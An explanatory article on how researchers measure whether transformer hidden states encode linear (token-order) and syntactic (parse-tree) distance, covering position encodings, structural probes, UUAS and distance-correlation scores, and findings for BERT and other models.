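# Whether transformers encode linear and syntactic distance between tokens, and how this is measured

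## What are linear and syntactic distance, and what does it mean to encode them?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that it revises repeatedly before producing output. The model learns to compute these numbers during training, usually by predicting missing or upcoming words. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for, so researchers have to examine the vectors to find out what a model has learned about language.

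Much of that search concerns sentence structure. Words appear in a sequence, but grammar can connect words that are far apart, such as a subject and its verb. Linear distance is how far apart two words are in the sequence, and syntactic distance is the number of steps between them in the sentence's parse tree. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) reported that the vectors of BERT, an early transformer, reflect syntactic distance even though the model had not been given parse trees. Researchers have since argued about what such a result means and have applied the method to much larger models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026) applied it to 13 models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters.

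### Tokens and hidden states

A transformer is a stack of layers, 24 in the larger version of BERT and 32 in the newer Mistral-7B. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, in proportions the model computes for each sentence. A small network then transforms each vector separately. Both operations add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes a single running vector for each token. The hidden state is the value of that vector after a given layer, and in the smaller BERT it consists of 768 numbers.

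Because of attention, the hidden state for "keys" differs between a sentence about a cabinet and one about a piano. In BERT, attention reaches in both directions, so this hidden state can reflect the whole sentence. In models that write text from left to right, including all 13 that Chen and Chin examined, attention reaches only backwards, so the hidden state for "keys" is the same whatever comes next. Information about a link between "keys" and a later word must therefore first appear in the later word's hidden state.

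Parse trees connect words, but transformers process tokens, which can be parts of words. For example, a tokenizer might split "rusty" into "rust" and "y". Researchers usually average the vectors of these pieces to get one vector for the word. Hewitt and Manning regard their scores for BERT as a lower bound because averaging may lose information.

### Two distances in one sentence

The linear distance between the i-th and j-th words of a sentence is |i − j|. In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", "keys" is word 2 and "rusty" is word 7, so the distance between them is 5. "Cabinet" and "are" are next to each other, so the distance between them is 1.

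Syntactic distance is measured on a tree, usually a dependency tree. *Dependency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines this tree as a set of directed links between words in which one word is the root, every other word has exactly one head, and a single path leads from the root down to each word. The head is the central word of a phrase, and a dependent modifies or completes the head. In "flight to Houston", for example, "flight" is the head of "Houston".

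Which word counts as the head is partly a matter of convention. The most widely used convention is Universal Dependencies, an open community project covering more than 100 languages. Its *Syntax* guidelines link content words to each other and attach function words, such as articles, prepositions and auxiliaries, to the content words they belong with. For a sentence like "Bill is honest", its *cop* page for English makes "honest" the root, with "Bill" as its subject and "is" as another dependent.

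In the example, these rules make "rusty" the root. "Keys" attaches to "rusty" as its subject, and "are" also attaches to "rusty". "Cabinet" attaches to "keys" as a modifier. The first "the" attaches to "keys", while "to" and the second "the" attach to "cabinet". Six links connect the seven words.

The syntactic distance between two words is the number of links, or edges, on the path between them, ignoring direction. "Keys" and "rusty" are 1 apart. The words "cabinet" and "are" sit next to each other in the string but are 3 apart in the tree, because the path between them runs through "keys" and "rusty". The table gives linear distances above the diagonal and syntactic distances below it.

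| | The | keys | to | the | cabinet | are | rusty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **keys** | 1 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **to** | 3 | 2 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **the** | 3 | 2 | 2 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **cabinet** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| **are** | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | – | 1 |
| **rusty** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | – |

The verb "are" is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the singular "cabinet" is right beside it. "Cabinet" is closer to "are" in the string (distance 1, against 4 for "keys"), but "keys" is closer in the tree (distance 2, against 3 for "cabinet"). Hewitt and Manning point to this pattern as a reason to take tree distance seriously, because it accounts for agreement even when another noun is closer to the verb in the string.

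Syntactic distance also depends on the kind of tree used. A constituency tree groups words into nested phrases, with the words at the ends of its branches. In the style illustrated in Jurafsky and Martin's *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing* (2026), "the keys to the cabinet" forms a noun phrase, "are rusty" forms a verb phrase, and the two meet at a node for the whole sentence. If we count edges through the phrase nodes and treat parts of speech as labels rather than nodes, "keys" and "rusty" are 6 edges apart, and so are "cabinet" and "are", whereas the dependency tree gives the two pairs different distances.

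The distance between two words can differ even among dependency trees. Universal Dependencies acknowledges that it treats function words differently from many versions of dependency grammar. It attaches the verb "be" to the adjective because, according to its *cop* page for all languages, Russian, Hebrew and other languages often leave the verb out, and a tree built around the adjective looks the same with or without it. A grammar that made "are" the root, with "keys" and "rusty" directly below it, would put those two words 2 apart instead of 1. So a claim that a model encodes syntactic distance always depends on an annotation scheme.

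### From distances to a tree, and from a tree to a score

To compare estimates of the distance between every pair of words in a sentence with an annotated parse, researchers usually first convert the estimates into a minimum spanning tree. This tree connects all the words without forming a loop and has the smallest possible total distance across its links. Kruskal's algorithm finds it by going through the pairs from the shortest distance to the longest, linking each pair unless the two words are already connected through other words, and stopping when all the words are connected.

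If the syntactic distances are perfect, this returns the right tree, because the pairs at distance 1 are exactly its edges. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved that distances and undirected trees determine each other, and noted that the ranking of the distances is enough to recover the tree. The distances don't give the direction of the edges, so nothing in the lower half of the table marks "rusty" as the root.

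Real estimates contain errors, and a single misjudged pair can make the algorithm miss an edge. If the estimates are all correct except for 0.9 between "cabinet" and "are" and 1.4 between "keys" and "rusty", the algorithm links "cabinet" to "are" first. When it reaches "keys" and "rusty", a path already joins them through "cabinet" and "are", so it discards the true link and recovers only five of the six edges.

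That fraction is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of edges in the annotated tree that also appear in the predicted tree. "Undirected" means that the score doesn't depend on which word is the head, and "unlabelled" means that it doesn't depend on the type of relation. Evaluations normally leave out punctuation. In the imagined case, UUAS is 5/6, or 83%.

A tree built from word order alone scores 50% on the example. If the estimates are the linear distances, the minimum spanning tree is a chain linking each word to the next. Its links are the–keys, keys–to, to–the, the–cabinet, cabinet–are and are–rusty. The first, fourth and last are true edges, so the tree recovers 3 out of 6. A random tree would recover fewer than two of the six on average, and its average score would fall as sentences got longer.

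The example is typical. Hewitt and Manning measured a UUAS of 48.9% for this adjacent-word baseline on a standard English test set. A model that encodes only word positions should be able to match that, so a score of 50% or 55% is very weak evidence of syntax. The overlap between linear and syntactic distance also confounds higher scores. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found that a probe is more likely to predict a link between two words when they are closer together.

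UUAS depends only on which links are in the tree, while the other common score, distance correlation, uses all pairs of words. For each word, it compares the ranking of its estimated distances to the other words with the ranking of the true ones, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Hewitt and Manning average the result over sentences of the same length, and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words, so that the most common lengths do not dominate the score. Word order alone can also raise this score, and their adjacent-word baseline reaches 0.58.

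How well the two distances agree can vary a good deal from word to word within one sentence. From "keys" to the other six words, the linear distances are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the syntactic distances are 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 1, a correlation of about −0.2. For the second "the", the correlation is about 0.7.

The two scores can also rank methods in opposite orders. Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared two ways of fitting the same simple distance function to the vectors of a multilingual BERT. One method fitted all the pairwise distances, as Hewitt and Manning had done, and the other fitted only the tree, as an ordinary parser does. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but the distance-fitting method had the higher correlation in all nine. The scores can disagree because a method only has to separate near pairs from far ones to get the tree right,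 but must also put the far pairs in order to get a good correlation. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively prefer UUAS, though a study of distance itself probably needs the correlation too.

Both scores require a treebank, a collection of sentences with trustworthy parses. Two English treebanks recur throughout this research. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) described one of them, the Penn Treebank, which contains more than 4.5 million words of American English, over half of them with syntactic annotation. Probing studies generally use its *Wall Street Journal* portion. Researchers convert its constituency trees by rule into an older dependency scheme, Stanford Dependencies. The baseline figures of 48.9% and 0.58 come from this data.

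The English Web Treebank is smaller and messier. Universal Dependencies' *UD English EWT* page lists 254,820 words in 16,622 sentences from weblogs, newsgroups, emails, reviews and Yahoo! answers. Annotators corrected the dependency links by hand to fit the Universal Dependencies scheme. Since both the text and the annotation scheme differ, scores on the two treebanks are not directly comparable.

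### Decodable, geometric, used

Researchers usually extract distances from a model with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from the hidden states of a larger one. They freeze the larger model, run treebank sentences through it and store the vectors from one layer. They then train the probe on most of the sentences, test it on the rest, and repeat this for the other layers. If the probe does well, they may say that the model "encodes" syntactic distance, a word that can cover claims of very different strength.

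The weakest claim is that the distance is decodable, meaning that some probe can recover it from the vectors. But as Hall Maudslay and colleagues observe, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data could learn any task. Given the vectors for a whole sentence, such a probe could work out the parse itself, as long as the vectors preserve the words and their order. The result would then mostly reflect the probe's abilities rather than the model's. Linear distance can also be decodable because transformers receive information about token order by design, though they aren't given syntactic trees. If each vector contains its word's position, the probe only has to subtract one position from another.

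A stronger claim is that the distance has a simple geometric form in the vectors. For example, Hewitt and Manning's structural probe tests whether one linear map, the same for every sentence, makes the squared distance between two words' vectors match the words' distance in the tree. They call this requirement an "extremely strict notion" of syntactic knowledge, and they accept that a deep neural network would almost certainly parse more accurately from the same vectors.

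Syntactic distance can be decodable from hidden states without matching the straight-line distance between them. For example, a model could store the position of each word's head as a plain number in that word's hidden state. "Keys" and "are" would both hold a 7, for "rusty", and "rusty" would hold a 0 because it has no head. A short program could follow these pointers and count the steps between any two words without error. But the stored values for "keys" and "are" would be identical although the words are 2 apart in the tree, and those for "keys" and "rusty" would be far apart although the words are directly linked. A probe that measured straight-line distance between the stored numbers would therefore perform badly on this model. A poor score from a geometric probe is evidence against one layout of the information, which may still be present in another.

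Neither claim establishes whether the model uses the distance. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on interpretability methods notes that probes in general show that information can be extracted, but this doesn't prove that the model relies on it. Correct output doesn't prove that the model uses distance either. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" may have carried forward a marker for a plural subject without using distance at all.

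To test whether a model uses the information it encodes, researchers change a hidden state while the model is running and measure the effects. Chen and Chin distinguish a representation that is causally active, meaning that altering it changes later representations inside the model, from one that the model's behaviour depends on. Their experiments tested for causal activity and left open whether behaviour depended on the representations.

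## Can the linear distance between tokens be read from hidden states?

A probe can find a word's position only if the hidden state contains information about word order. Some transformers add position information to the token vectors at the input, while others use it only inside attention, so whether linear distance can be read from hidden states depends partly on the model's design.

### How word order enters a transformer

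An attention head updates a token's vector by scoring every token it can access, converting the scores into weights that add up to 1, and taking a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. Each score is the dot product of a "query" vector from the token being updated and a "key" vector from the token being scored.

If queries and keys depend only on the words, reordering a sentence reorders the attention scores without changing their values. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (Cirrincione, 2026) proves that the outputs are then the same vectors in a new order. "Dog" would have the same hidden state in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", in every layer. The result holds only if every token can attend to every other, as in BERT, although Cirrincione states it for transformers in general. In models that generate text from left to right, a causal mask blocks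 attention to later tokens, so "dog" can attend only to itself in "dog bites man", but to all three words in "man bites dog".

Most models also have an explicit position encoding. An absolute encoding adds a position-specific vector to each token's input vector. BERT learns these vectors during training. The original transformer instead fixed the k-th pair of components for position i at sin(ω<sub>k</sub>i) and cos(ω<sub>k</sub>i), with a different frequency ω<sub>k</sub> for each pair. The squared distance between the vectors for positions i and j is then 2 Σ<sub>k</sub> (1 − cos ω<sub>k</sub>(i − j)), which depends only on how far apart the positions are. The geometry of such a model's input therefore reflects linear distance before any training.

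Relative encodings adjust the attention scores rather than the token vectors. For example, ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens. The T5 model learns a separate adjustment for each of 32 ranges of distance, which are narrow for close tokens and wide for distant ones.

Rotary encodings, now the most common choice in open models, rotate the query and key by angles proportional to their positions. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, set out the algebra. If R(m) is the rotation for position m, the score between a query q at position m and a key k at position n is

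(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = q · R(n − m)k.

The two positions affect the score only through their difference, so positions 2 and 7 give the same score as 102 and 107 if the queries and keys are the same. The rotation applies to temporary copies, not to the hidden state.

Syntax researchers have studied models with all three kinds of position encoding. Among the models that Vigneaux and colleagues probed, BERT uses learned absolute vectors, DeBERTa uses a relative encoding, and ModernBERT uses a rotary one.

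### Why position and distance are different targets

Subtracting one token's recovered position from another's gives the linear distance between them. Suppose a linear probe estimates a token's position as w · h + b, where h is the token's hidden state and w and b are learned when the probe is trained. The estimates for two tokens differ by w · (h<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>j</sub>), and the absolute value of this difference is the estimated linear distance. So if a model stores position along a line, it also stores linear distance, which a probe can recover as the straight-line distance between the hidden states once they are projected onto that line.

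The distance between two tokens does not determine their positions. A distance of 5 fits positions 2 and 7 as well as 102 and 107, and even a full set of pairwise distances does not determine where the sequence starts or which direction it runs. A model with rotary position embeddings can use the distance between two tokens without storing either position. So when a probe fails to find position, the model may still have access to the distance.

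If a probe misjudges each token's position by about 3 tokens, and the errors are independent, it will misjudge the distance between two tokens by about 4. That error is small across a document but large within a sentence, where many distances are below 5. Errors that neighbouring tokens share would cancel when one position is subtracted from the other, but the main studies of position test one token at a time, so they don't show how much cancels.

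### What position probes have found

In BERT, exact position is easy to read from the first few layers but harder to read from later ones. Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, trained a probe to find the n-th token of a *Wall Street Journal* sentence, for n from 2 to 9. The probe was a single linear unit that received one hidden state at a time, so it could not count tokens itself. It scored each token, and the highest-scoring token was its answer. The training set had 21,142 sentences and the test set had 2,999.

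With hidden states from layers 1 to 3 of the smaller BERT, accuracy was almost perfect for every n. A probe that accurate would give the exact distance between any two of these tokens. From layer 4 onwards, accuracy dropped sharply as n increased. Accuracy was lowest when the probe received input vectors without their position component, which confirms that the words alone did not account for the earlier results. The words probably still helped when n was small because, as Lin and colleagues note, only a few kinds of word tend to begin a sentence.

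Hierarchy became easier to read from the hidden states as linear position became harder to read. Another of their probes was trained to identify the main auxiliary verb, which is "will" in "the cat that can meow will sleep". The main auxiliary always came first in the training sentences, so the probe could have learned to pick the first auxiliary. In the test sentences, another auxiliary came before the main one. Accuracy on these sentences rose steeply over the first four layers of the smaller BERT and stayed near perfect from layer 4 to layer 11.

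Lin and colleagues concluded that BERT replaces positional information with hierarchical information, but the evidence for a complete replacement is weaker than these two curves suggest. A single linear unit can fail to recover position because the information has changed form, even if it is still present. The hierarchical results were also uneven. Probes on both sizes of BERT did poorly at finding the subject noun "bee" in phrases like "the queen's bee can sting", and on the larger BERT they also failed with "the queen bee".

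Studying BERT alone can't show how much of this pattern comes from its absolute position encoding. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) trained three otherwise matched models with different position encodings. Each had six layers, attended in both directions and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text to predict missing words. The researchers then trained linear probes on 400 documents of 512 tokens and tested them on 100 more.

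One probe predicted a token's position in the document. Another predicted how far through its sentence the token was, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each probe explained. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe did no better than always guessing the average.

| Target | Encoding | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
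|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in document | Absolute | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| | Relative | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| | Rotary | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Place in sentence | Absolute | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| | Relative | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| | Rotary | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

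Position in the document depended heavily on the encoding. It was almost fully recoverable in the early layers of the absolute model and never more than weakly recoverable in the rotary one. In the last layer it was hard to recover from any of them. (For the absolute model's last layer, the paper's text gives 0.34 instead of 0.24, which doesn't change the pattern.)

Lequeu and colleagues traced at least part of the final drop to the training task. They built a fourth model that kept positional and word information in separate parts of each vector. Position became much harder to recover in the last layer when the output layer used both parts to predict words, but there was no comparable loss in a version that used only the word part.

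Even with a high R², predicted positions can have errors that matter within a sentence. Positions spread evenly over 512 tokens have a standard deviation of about 148 tokens, so an R² of 0.99 still leaves a typical error of about 15 tokens. Predictions with that error can place a word in roughly the right part of a document but can't distinguish its neighbour from a word five places away, unless nearby tokens share most of the error. Lin and colleagues' test covered only eight positions, but it is better evidence that BERT's early layers encode exact distances.

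The results for a word's position in its sentence are more relevant to syntax, and they differ much less between position encodings. The rotary model's best R² of 0.73 corresponds to a typical error of about 3 tokens in a 20-token sentence. So a model without absolute encodings can still encode a word's position in its sentence fairly well, and differences between the estimated positions would rank distances within the sentence roughly correctly.

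Some of this success may come from the words themselves. For example, the punctuation mark that ends a sentence always has the value 1, so a probe can predict that value by recognising the mark. In the fourth model, the word part gave an R² of up to 0.76 for place in the sentence, while the position part never gave more than 0.06, which also suggests a source other than the position vectors. The model may compute a token's place from nearby words and sentence boundaries, helped by relative distances inside attention.

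### Position without absolute encodings

Large models with rotary position embeddings do encode some absolute position, mostly near the start of the text. Ruscio and colleagues examined models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They predicted each attention head's scores from the distance between tokens, allowing a separate value for every distance, and then measured how much adding the two tokens' absolute positions improved the prediction. For the first five tokens, R² rose by 0.25 to 0.31 on average. The gain was below 0.04 by the thirteenth token and below 0.02 after the twenty-fifth.

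They identify two causes. The causal mask makes a token near the start spread its attention over fewer tokens than a later one, so its attention weights depend on its position. The first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state is the same whatever follows, and later tokens can use it as a fixed reference point. When they removed the mask without retraining, the effect fell to between 9% and 35% of its original size.

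This matters for syntactic probing because researchers commonly run treebank sentences through a model one at a time. Sentences in the English Web Treebank average about 15 words, so most of their words fall in the early positions, where the absolute position signal is strongest. A syntactic probe may therefore have access to position even when the model uses a rotary encoding.

Ruscio and colleagues also found that the direction in the hidden states that best predicts position does not necessarily have much influence on attention. When they removed this direction in a small Llama model, position's effect on attention scores fell by only 3%, whereas switching off 52 randomly chosen attention heads reduced it by 17%.

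A causal mask can give a transformer positional information even without a positional encoding. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models of 1.3 billion parameters with and without encodings and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. The model without an encoding reached 13.10, compared with 13.05 for learned absolute vectors and 12.51 for ALiBi.

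Haviv and colleagues then trained a probe, a small nonlinear network, on each layer to predict which of 1,024 positions a token held. In the model without a position encoding, the probe did no better than chance at the start of the network. Within four layers it was more accurate than the probe on the ALiBi model, and by the middle of the network it was about as accurate as the probe on the model with learned position vectors. Accuracy declined in the final layers of all the models, as it did in the encoders that Lequeu and colleagues trained.

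Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the causal mask lets a model estimate how many tokens come before the current one. To check this, they trained models without the mask to predict missing words. These models had a perplexity of 147 without positional encoding and about 4 with it, so the mask seems to be essential when a model has no positional encoding.

The model without a positional encoding also relies on word order in some form. Shuffling the tokens before a word raised the model's average loss, another measure of prediction error, from about 4 to about 11. This doesn't show that the model uses the absolute positions that the probe recovered, because shuffling also destroys phrases and the links between neighbouring words.

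### How averaging produces a trace of distance

A simple calculation shows how a mask can produce position without any learning. At the start of training, a model's weights are small random numbers, so attention is spread almost evenly. The output of an attention head at position m is then close to the plain average of m vectors, one for each token so far:

o<sub>m</sub> = (v<sub>1</sub> + v<sub>2</sub> + … + v<sub>m</sub>) / m.

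If these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, which is nearly true of random vectors with hundreds of components, the squared length of their average is 1/m. Later tokens therefore have shorter vectors.

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, proposed this shrinkage as the source of positional information. They derived that, in an untrained first layer, the components of the attention output at position m have variance d²σ⁴/m, where d is the number of components and σ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. With their d = 768 and σ = 0.02, the variance is about 0.094 at position 1, 0.0094 at position 10 and 0.0002 at position 512. Neighbouring positions late in the sequence have almost the same variance, which would explain why Haviv and colleagues' probe became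 less accurate there.

Transformers regularly rescale their vectors to a standard size, which could erase the signal. Chi and colleagues argue that the signal survives because the model adds the attention output to the token's own vector before rescaling. The proportions of the two therefore change with position, and rescaling doesn't undo that. A probe could recover position from a random, frozen model that received random vectors instead of text, and it did better with more layers. After training, the lowest layer still followed the predicted curve closely, but higher layers departed from it.

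The same averages also differ in direction. For two positions m < n, the averages have m vectors in common. Their dot product is m × 1/(mn) = 1/n, and dividing by their lengths, 1/√m and 1/√n, gives

cos(o<sub>m</sub>, o<sub>n</sub>) = √(m/n).

This quantity is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The vector at position 10 has a similarity of 0.95 with the one at position 9, 0.71 with the one at position 5 and 0.32 with the one at position 1. Nearby positions have more similar vectors because they average mostly the same vectors. Adding each token's own vector back in lowers the similarities but, in this idealised case, doesn't change their order.

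Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, looked for this pattern in six-layer models with causal masks and no positional encodings, which they trained on tasks such as adding numbers and reversing strings of digits. For each token k, they compared all pairs of positions i < j up to k and measured how often token k was more similar to the nearer token, j, than to i. A score of 1 means that similarity always ranks the tokens by distance, and random similarities score about 0.5.

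The input vectors scored between 0.47 and 0.58. After one layer, untrained models scored between 0.97 and 0.99 and stayed near that level through all six layers. Trained models scored between 0.80 and 0.95 after one layer, peaked in the second or third, and ended between 0.76 and 0.85. The pattern was absent in a comparison model without a mask. Making the initial weights ten times larger also largely removed it, lowering the first-layer score to 0.55. This fits the averaging account, since larger weights make attention less even.

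The causal mask and the initial weights produce this pattern, and training weakened it in these experiments, so finding it in a trained model is not evidence that the model has learned to represent distance. Chi and colleagues' random model raises the same doubt about position probes. A successful probe on a trained model may be detecting a signal that was present before training, so the fair comparison is with an untrained copy. Still, a model could learn to use a signal that was already there.

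Zuo and colleagues argue that similarity explains more than variance does. When they applied the same scoring to the lengths of the vectors, untrained models scored at least 0.90 after the first layer, but the last layers of trained models scored between 0.43 and 0.85. They also trained probes to predict a token's position. In almost all layers, the probes did better using the token's similarity to the last token than using its variance or even its whole hidden state.

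However, that comparison favours similarity because similarity is computed from two vectors. All the sequences had 32 tokens, so the idealised similarity to the last token is √(m/32), from which m can be calculated. Variance can be computed from one hidden state, so a token's position could be estimated from its own state alone. The two accounts are compatible because both follow from the same averages. Zuo and colleagues say that neither is likely to explain fully how their models solve tasks that depend on position.

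Cosine similarity is also a poor measure of linear distance itself, because in the formula it depends on the ratio of the positions rather than their difference. Positions 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.71, and so do positions 10 and 20, although the first pair is 1 apart and the second is 10 apart. The score doesn't reflect this because it only compares tokens that come before the same token. It shows that similarity can rank earlier tokens by distance, which is a weaker result than recovering the distance between any two tokens.

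### A count that a model uses

The best evidence that a model uses linear distance comes from a study of distance in characters rather than tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters have appeared since the last line break, compare that number with the width of earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit. The remaining space is a linear distance, in characters, from the current position to the edge of the line.

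A linear probe on the hidden states after an early layer predicted the count accurately, with an R² of 0.985. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation.

The curve helps the model compare two counts. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for line width, with a small offset. The match is strongest when the count is slightly below the width, so these heads respond near the end of the line. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the space left. This wouldn't work if the two counts were stored on straight lines, because their product would keep growing instead of peaking at the right distance.

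Gurnee and colleagues then showed that the model uses the character count by changing the representation while the model ran. Removing the dimensions that held the count harmed predictions of line breaks much more than other predictions. In one prompt, the current line had 42 characters, the limit was 50 and the next word was "aluminum", which didn't fit. Replacing the average vector for 42 with the average for a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

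*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports removing a character-count representation from a model's hidden states. This had little effect at ordinary line widths, but line-breaking errors increased as the lines got wider. The model apparently had enough other information to place the breaks at ordinary widths, so it may not always need such a count.

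## Can syntactic distance be read from hidden states?

Transformers never receive parse trees, so they must compute any syntactic distance in their hidden states from the text. A probe for syntactic distance needs more than one dimension, whereas token positions fit on a line. In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", for example, the first "the", "cabinet" and "rusty" are each 1 step from "keys" in the parse tree and 2 steps from one another, and three points on a line can't all be equally far apart.

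### The structural probe

The probe that Hewitt and Manning designed consists of a single matrix, B, with k rows and m columns, where m is the length of a hidden state. Multiplying a hidden state h by B gives a new vector of k numbers, each a weighted sum of the components of h. The predicted syntactic distance between words i and j is the squared straight-line distance between their new vectors:

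d<sub>B</sub>(h<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>j</sub>)² = ‖B(h<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>j</sub>)‖².

Hidden states carry many kinds of information, so the distance between two unmodified hidden states may reflect syntax only weakly. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, the accompanying blog post, explains that the matrix B picks out a part of the space where distances follow the syntax tree. The probe applies the same B to every word of every sentence, so it can't adjust to a particular sentence or combine information from other words.

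Training looks for the B that minimises the average error over pairs of words:

min<sub>B</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> (1/|s|²) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> | d<sub>T</sub>(w<sub>i</sub>, w<sub>j</sub>) − d<sub>B</sub>(h<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>j</sub>)² |.

Here s is a sentence of |s| words and d<sub>T</sub> is the distance in the annotated tree. Dividing by |s|² stops long sentences from dominating, since a sentence has |s|² ordered pairs of words. Hewitt and Manning squared the predicted distance because this worked better than the plain distance, but they left open why.

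They trained the probe on the standard training portion of the Penn Treebank, which contains 39,831 sentences according to *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025). They made at most 40 passes through the data and divided the step size by ten whenever the error on a separate set of sentences stopped improving.

A small case shows how the loss and the tree score relate. Take only "keys", "cabinet", "are" and "rusty" from the example, as if they were the whole sentence, and suppose the probe makes these predictions:

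| Pair | True distance | Predicted squared distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| are–rusty | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| keys–cabinet | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| cabinet–are | 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| keys–rusty | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| keys–are | 2 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| cabinet–rusty | 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

The errors add up to 2.8. The formula counts each pair twice, once in each order, so the loss is 5.6/16 = 0.35.

To build the spanning tree, Kruskal's algorithm first links "are" to "rusty", then "keys" to "cabinet", then "cabinet" to "are". All four words are now connected, so the algorithm never adds the true edge between "keys" and "rusty". The tree has two of the three correct edges, so its UUAS is 67%.

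If the prediction for "cabinet" and "are" rose from 1.3 to 1.7, the loss would fall only slightly, to 0.30. But 1.7 is more than the 1.6 for "keys" and "rusty", so the algorithm would choose the true edge and UUAS would rise to 100%. Training minimises the loss and doesn't directly optimise the tree, so a small improvement in the loss can change UUAS a lot or not at all.

Distances don't show which word in a linked pair is the head, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix, B, to predict each word's depth, the number of edges between it and the root. The squared length of the mapped vector, ‖Bh<sub>i</sub>‖², should equal the depth, which is 0 for "rusty", 1 for "keys" and "are", and 2 for "cabinet". The deeper word of each linked pair is the dependent. The depth probe's two scores are how often the word with the smallest predicted depth is the true root, and the rank correlation between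 predicted and true depths.

### The 2019 results

Hewitt and Manning tested two sizes of BERT and an older model, ELMo, which uses recurrent layers instead of attention. They compared these models with four baselines that should help a parser but can't parse on their own. The table gives their results on the Penn Treebank test set.

| Source of the distances | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
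|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent words linked | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| Context-free word vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Average of nearby word vectors | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Random, untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
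| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The context-free vectors come from ELMo's input layer, which builds each word's vector from its spelling alone. They do badly on distance partly because repeated words get identical vectors. If "the" occurs twice in a sentence, the predicted distance between the two is 0, so the algorithm links them first. Yet these vectors identify the root more than half the time, presumably because roots are usually verbs and a verb's vector indicates its part of speech.

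The third baseline represents each word as a weighted average of the sentence's context-free vectors, with weights that halve with each extra step of linear distance from the word. This adds information about word order, but its UUAS is only 2.8 points higher than that of linking adjacent words.

The random recurrent layer is a more demanding comparison. It has the same form as one of ELMo's layers and mixes information across the sentence, but it is untrained. A probe on its output beats the adjacent-word baseline by almost 11 points. Hewitt and Manning inspected the resulting trees and found mostly simple departures from a left-to-right chain. BERT-large scores 33.6 points above the adjacent-word baseline but only 22.7 above the random layer, and the smaller margin is the better estimate of what training contributed.

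Hewitt and Manning concluded that the vectors implicitly embed entire syntax trees. The results support an approximate version of that claim. A 20-word sentence has 19 edges, so with 82.5% of edges correct, the predicted tree would get about three wrong.

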